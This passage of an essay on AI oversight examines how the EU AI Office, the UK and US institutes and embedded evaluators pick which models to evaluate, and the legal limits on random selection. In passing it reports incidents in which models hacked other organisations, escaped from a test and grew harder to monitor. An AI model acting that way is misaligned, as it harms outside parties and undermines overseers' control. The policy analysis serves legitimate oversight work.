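The gain is greatest where experts judge every answer by hand. If judging took 70% of the staff time, running 80% fewer tests would allow about 45 evaluations a year. But choosing each test based on the previous result can delay the evaluation. If an expert needs a day to return each verdict, 40 tests in sequence take 40 working days, while several experts could judge a batch of 200 in less time. Choosing tests in small batches would keep some of the saving with a shorter delay.

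The adaptive benchmarks are also least useful for the newest dangers. An oversight body that has just written a test for a new threat doesn't have answers from 3,000 earlier models to calibrate it, and it can't realistically collect that many at 20 evaluations a year.

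## How AI oversight bodies choose their targets now

An oversight body can evaluate only the targets it can access, whatever its capacity. In the EU, the law sets the conditions for access, while in Britain and the United States access depends mostly on which companies agree to it. None of the main bodies seems to have published a rule for dividing evaluations between enforcement and learning, so outsiders have to infer each body's priorities from its powers and actions.

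### When the EU AI Office can evaluate a model

The AI Act covers both general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and the AI systems that companies build. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for the models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The European Commission, which runs the Office, calls informal technical dialogues with providers (the companies that put models on the market) a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when these are not sufficient. Christoph describes those powers as graduated. The Office can demand information, evaluate the model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

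*Article 92* of the EU AI Act sets out two grounds on which the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model. The first is to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, when the information the Office has gathered by formal request is insufficient. The second is to investigate the systemic risks of the most advanced models, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". In either case, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

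These grounds correspond roughly to enforcement and learning. In an evaluation for compliance, the Office looks for a violation. It can evaluate systemic risk without suspecting that a provider has broken a rule, so it could use such an evaluation to find out whether a new kind of model is dangerous.

The compliance ground can distort what the Office learns, because whether it applies depends on the quality of a provider's paperwork. Suppose the body in the running example faces the same condition and the new type is bad, with 24 of its 40 systems in violation. The body asks every developer of the new type for information. The replies are insufficient for 8 of the 16 compliant systems but for only 6 of the 24 offending ones, whose developers took more care with their replies. The body may then evaluate only those 14 systems and will find violations in 6, or 43%, when the true rate is 60%.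 It cannot evaluate the other 18 offenders. The Office could reduce this problem by treating a reply as insufficient whenever nobody can verify it without access to the model, but Article 92 does not define "insufficient".

The systemic-risk ground has no such condition, although it applies only to models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. Christoph describes this ground as depending on an alert from the panel, but the words "in particular" suggest that an alert is the main example and not a requirement. If so, the Office may evaluate one of these models simply because it knows too little about the model's risks.

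The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a panel of 60 independent experts whose tasks include advising on evaluation methods. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the Office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and can include information it gathered itself. It can therefore draw attention to a danger that no company has reported. But it needs a reason for suspicion first, so alerts are unlikely to reveal problems where nobody has looked. The Office can choose whether to act on an alert.

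The European Commission followed with detailed rules in July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can require a provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests. The Commission can also keep a standing list of outside experts and appoint them without a new selection procedure, which would help when an incident creates sudden work. The chapter on evaluations explains how the Commission gets access to models and appoints experts, but it has no rule for choosing which models to evaluate.

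### Whom the AI Office has questioned so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

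The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The copyright requests were ordinary enforcement, since the Office sent them to companies that already showed signs of a violation. It seems to have sent the security questions to the companies it knew least about, which is closer to exploration. But it may also have skipped some companies because they were cooperative, and cooperation is weak evidence that a company's models are safe. Christoph had pointed out in May that the Office could instead question every company that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This would have given it comparable answers from all of them, but also more replies to read.

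In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had hacked other organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Answers to that question, which goes beyond the incidents, could help the Office decide what to examine at other developers.

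Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, so it may not cover models that escape from a test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc's account suggests that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. If that argument fails, the Office will have used scarce staff on a case that ends without a fine, although it will still have learned how the safeguards failed.

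The publicly reported steps up to early December were all requests for information, not model evaluations. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, signatories object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models come closest to a published selection rule. The Commission places more trust in companies that signed the code of practice, while others can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. This saves work and rewards companies for signing, but the summer's incidents happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code.

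The share of evaluations done for learning does not seem to have been published. The Office does learn in other ways. In November, for example, it presented a survey of technical developments to its advisory forum, covering AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office has opened three channels for outsiders to report violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one of them, a complaint tool that anyone can use to report AI systems the Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

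A separate channel serves companies that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them complain about problems such as missing documentation, weak cybersecurity or a failure to assess risks. They must identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint. Such a company can notice faults that ordinary users can't see, but it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on, even though the Commission treats complaints confidentially.

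The Commission launched the whistleblower tool in November 2025. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who can use it. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that only this channel of the three allows anonymity. It is probably the most useful for learning, since insiders can report weak security or unreleased models that no customer would know about.

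The Office has not said how it will rank complaints against its own priorities. Complaints could take up a lot of its time, because it has to check whether each one is eligible and examine the evidence.

### High-risk systems and the time before enforcement

National authorities will enforce most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These authorities will oversee many systems from many companies, so they will resemble the body in the running example more closely than the AI Office does. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments delayed them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

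The delay gives national authorities time to find out how common various faults are before they have to punish anyone. They could evaluate systems whose providers volunteer, try out their tests, and measure how often two teams of evaluators reach the same verdict. Volunteers are probably better behaved than other companies, so authorities could not use these results to estimate how common violations are, but they would still learn which tests work and how long an evaluation takes.

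Not all countries are ready to use the time. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Act also requires providers to enter many high-risk systems in an EU database. Once they have done so, authorities will be able to draw a random sample from it.

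### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and can't force companies to give it access, so it tests models whose developers agree and models that anyone can download. It has concentrated on the most capable models, sometimes testing them in the days before release.

Since the institute can't punish anyone, it uses its evaluations mainly to learn what models can do and to help developers fix the problems it finds. The evaluations can't show how common violations are across the industry, because a developer that keeps its model private and refuses a test has no chance of being selected, and the developers that refuse may be the ones with the most to hide. The institute does not seem to have published a rule for dividing its evaluators among developers or threats, or between familiar dangers and new ones.

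CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the US Department of Commerce and also relies on voluntary agreements. In a June 2025 statement, the department told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might endanger national security, and to assess foreign AI systems. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could run the models on its own servers because DeepSeek had released their weights.

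CAISI's targets therefore depend on national security and on its access to models. A model that discriminates against job applicants would not be a priority, even if it harmed many people. CAISI does not seem to have published what share of its evaluation capacity goes to exploratory work either.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

The White House has asked AI companies to bring in evaluators themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the administration in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". By then, the companies must also announce how they will introduce controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal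 standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, when the companies also aim to have had a committee of independent board members review compliance.

Each of the six companies is to have an auditor, so the accord does not select among them. The published commitments leave largely open what the auditors will examine. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which was the arrangement in Gujarat before the experiment there, when auditors left most violations out of their reports. The AI auditors may be more honest, since they are more visible and have reputations to protect, but the accord's deadlines do not ensure it.

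Two of the six companies already have outside evaluators working inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six people from METR would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
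|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. It is unclear whether either company will count its embedded evaluators as the external auditor under the accord.

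Embedded evaluators are in a good position to learn. They can follow up something odd on the day they notice it, and a developer can't easily hide a risky experiment from people who are always there. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can act on what they find, while METR can only publish. Companies also decide whether to invite embedded evaluators, so the arrangement provides no information about developers that choose not to.

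Evaluators may become more lenient the longer they work with the same company, as Florida's restaurant inspectors seem to have done with the restaurants they inspected. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 factory audits in which auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence it reviews for requiring auditors to rotate is mixed, because a new auditor has to learn how the company works.

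The embedded evaluators also come from the small pool of experts that regulators need. Before appointing an expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could make METR or Apollo Research harder to appoint, though it does not automatically exclude them.

### Thresholds, incidents, complaints and random draws

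To see how other fields choose targets, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, most of them American.

| How the scheme selects targets | Schemes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the rule covers | 5 | Nursing homes, company accounts |
| The audited company decides | 3 | Software quality, environmental self-audits |
| Complaints | 2 | Clinical trials |
| Risk | 1 | Medical devices |
| Risk and complaints | 1 | Medicines already on sale |
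| Random draw | 1 | Telecommunications equipment already on sale |

Raji and colleagues observe that public inspectors tend to choose whom to inspect based on complaints or risk because they have too few staff to visit everyone. One of the 13 schemes selects at random, but this does not show how rare random selection is, because the schemes are examples, not a full list, and omit cases such as the IRS's random tax audits.

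AI law has added a rule that is not in the table, the compute threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The Office may evaluate a model above the threshold on the systemic-risk ground, but the threshold doesn't determine which of these models it evaluates. The threshold's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on past evaluations, so it can't create a feedback loop. Developers also know the figure before anyone has tested the model. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same dangerous ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. If the scientific panel notices such a model, it can correct the omission by alerting the Office.

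Incidents are better evidence that something is wrong. They led to the October requests, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under a different law after sexualised images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. But an incident reveals a violation only after the harm has occurred, and some become known only because the company discloses them. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. A regulator that responds only to disclosed incidents gives developers a reason to disclose less.

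The evidence on whether complaints reveal real problems is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted later inspection results, and reports of side effects pointed to real problems with new vaccines. In other research, people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets. Raji and colleagues recommend a national system for reporting AI incidents that corrects for differences in who tends to report. They add that people harmed by an algorithm often don't know that anyone used one, or can't prove what it did.

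A random draw can find violations that nobody has reported, but it requires a complete list of targets. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should have a complete list of those models. Where companies don't have to register their systems, an oversight body could draw only from the systems it has heard of, and it could not generalize the results to the rest.

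### Legal limits in the EU

EU law does not forbid random evaluations, but a regulator has to justify them. The principle of proportionality requires a measure to suit its purpose, go no further than necessary, and impose no excessive burden. If the AI Office wanted to know how common a fault was, it would have to explain why it could not find out from documents. It could more easily defend a week of tests through an ordinary interface than three months of access to the model's weights. The July regulation similarly requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

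Equal treatment requires a regulator to treat companies in comparable situations alike unless it has an objective reason not to. A random draw in which every provider has the same chance of selection easily meets this requirement. If some providers have a higher chance, the Office would need to be able to explain why, and a written risk score would help. A preference for companies that seem cooperative would be harder to defend.

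When the Office asks for access to a model, it must also state its purpose and reasons. The EU's Court of Justice enforced a similar duty in competition law in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), when it annulled a long demand for information because the Commission had explained it too vaguely. Saying only that a model was drawn at random might not be enough. The Office's request would be easier to defend if it had already published a plan explaining what the draw was meant to measure.

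Farm subsidies provide a precedent. Commission Regulation (EC) No 1122/2009 required national authorities to randomly select 20–25% of the minimum number of farmers they had to inspect, so that the sample would be representative, and to select the others by risk. Tax agencies use similar mixed samples. But checking farmers is easier to justify because they had applied for public money, and the regulation, unlike Article 92, expressly required some random selection.

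Before testing a model for compliance, the AI Office would have to request information from its provider. It could choose providers at random for these requests, then evaluate the models for which the replies left real doubt. It could probably choose models with systemic risk at random and evaluate them without this step, though no court seems to have considered the question.

### Legal limits in the United States

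In the United States, Congress would have to give an oversight body the power to demand access, and the Constitution would limit how the body used it. The leading case on those limits began in 1975, when a workplace safety inspector arrived at a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The inspector told the owner that nobody had complained and that the company had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant.

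In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court agreed with the owner but did not require the agency to suspect a violation. An agency can get a warrant by presenting specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Court did not want inspectors to have unlimited freedom to decide whom to search and when. The lottery that OSHA later used to choose among hazardous workplaces fits this reasoning well, but an inspector's hunch does not, even though hunches worked well in Gujarat and Senegal.

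The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four that it had recognised: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. An AI regulator should not assume that the Court would add AI to this list.

Demands for documents are easier to justify than searches. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court held that an agency with the necessary powers may investigate on mere suspicion that the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not." An American oversight body could therefore demand information fairly freely in order to learn, as long as its demands were relevant and not too broad. It would also need no warrant to test weights that a developer has published. Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply when a government evaluator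 demands a private model's weights, but such a demand seems closer to a search than to a request for records.

A neutral plan can give companies different chances of selection. The body in the running example could select flagged systems with a probability of 40% and all others with a probability of 2.5%, as long as it wrote down the groups and probabilities before the draw and based them on criteria it could explain to a judge. Letting evaluators replace a company in the draw with one they found more interesting would weaken its case.
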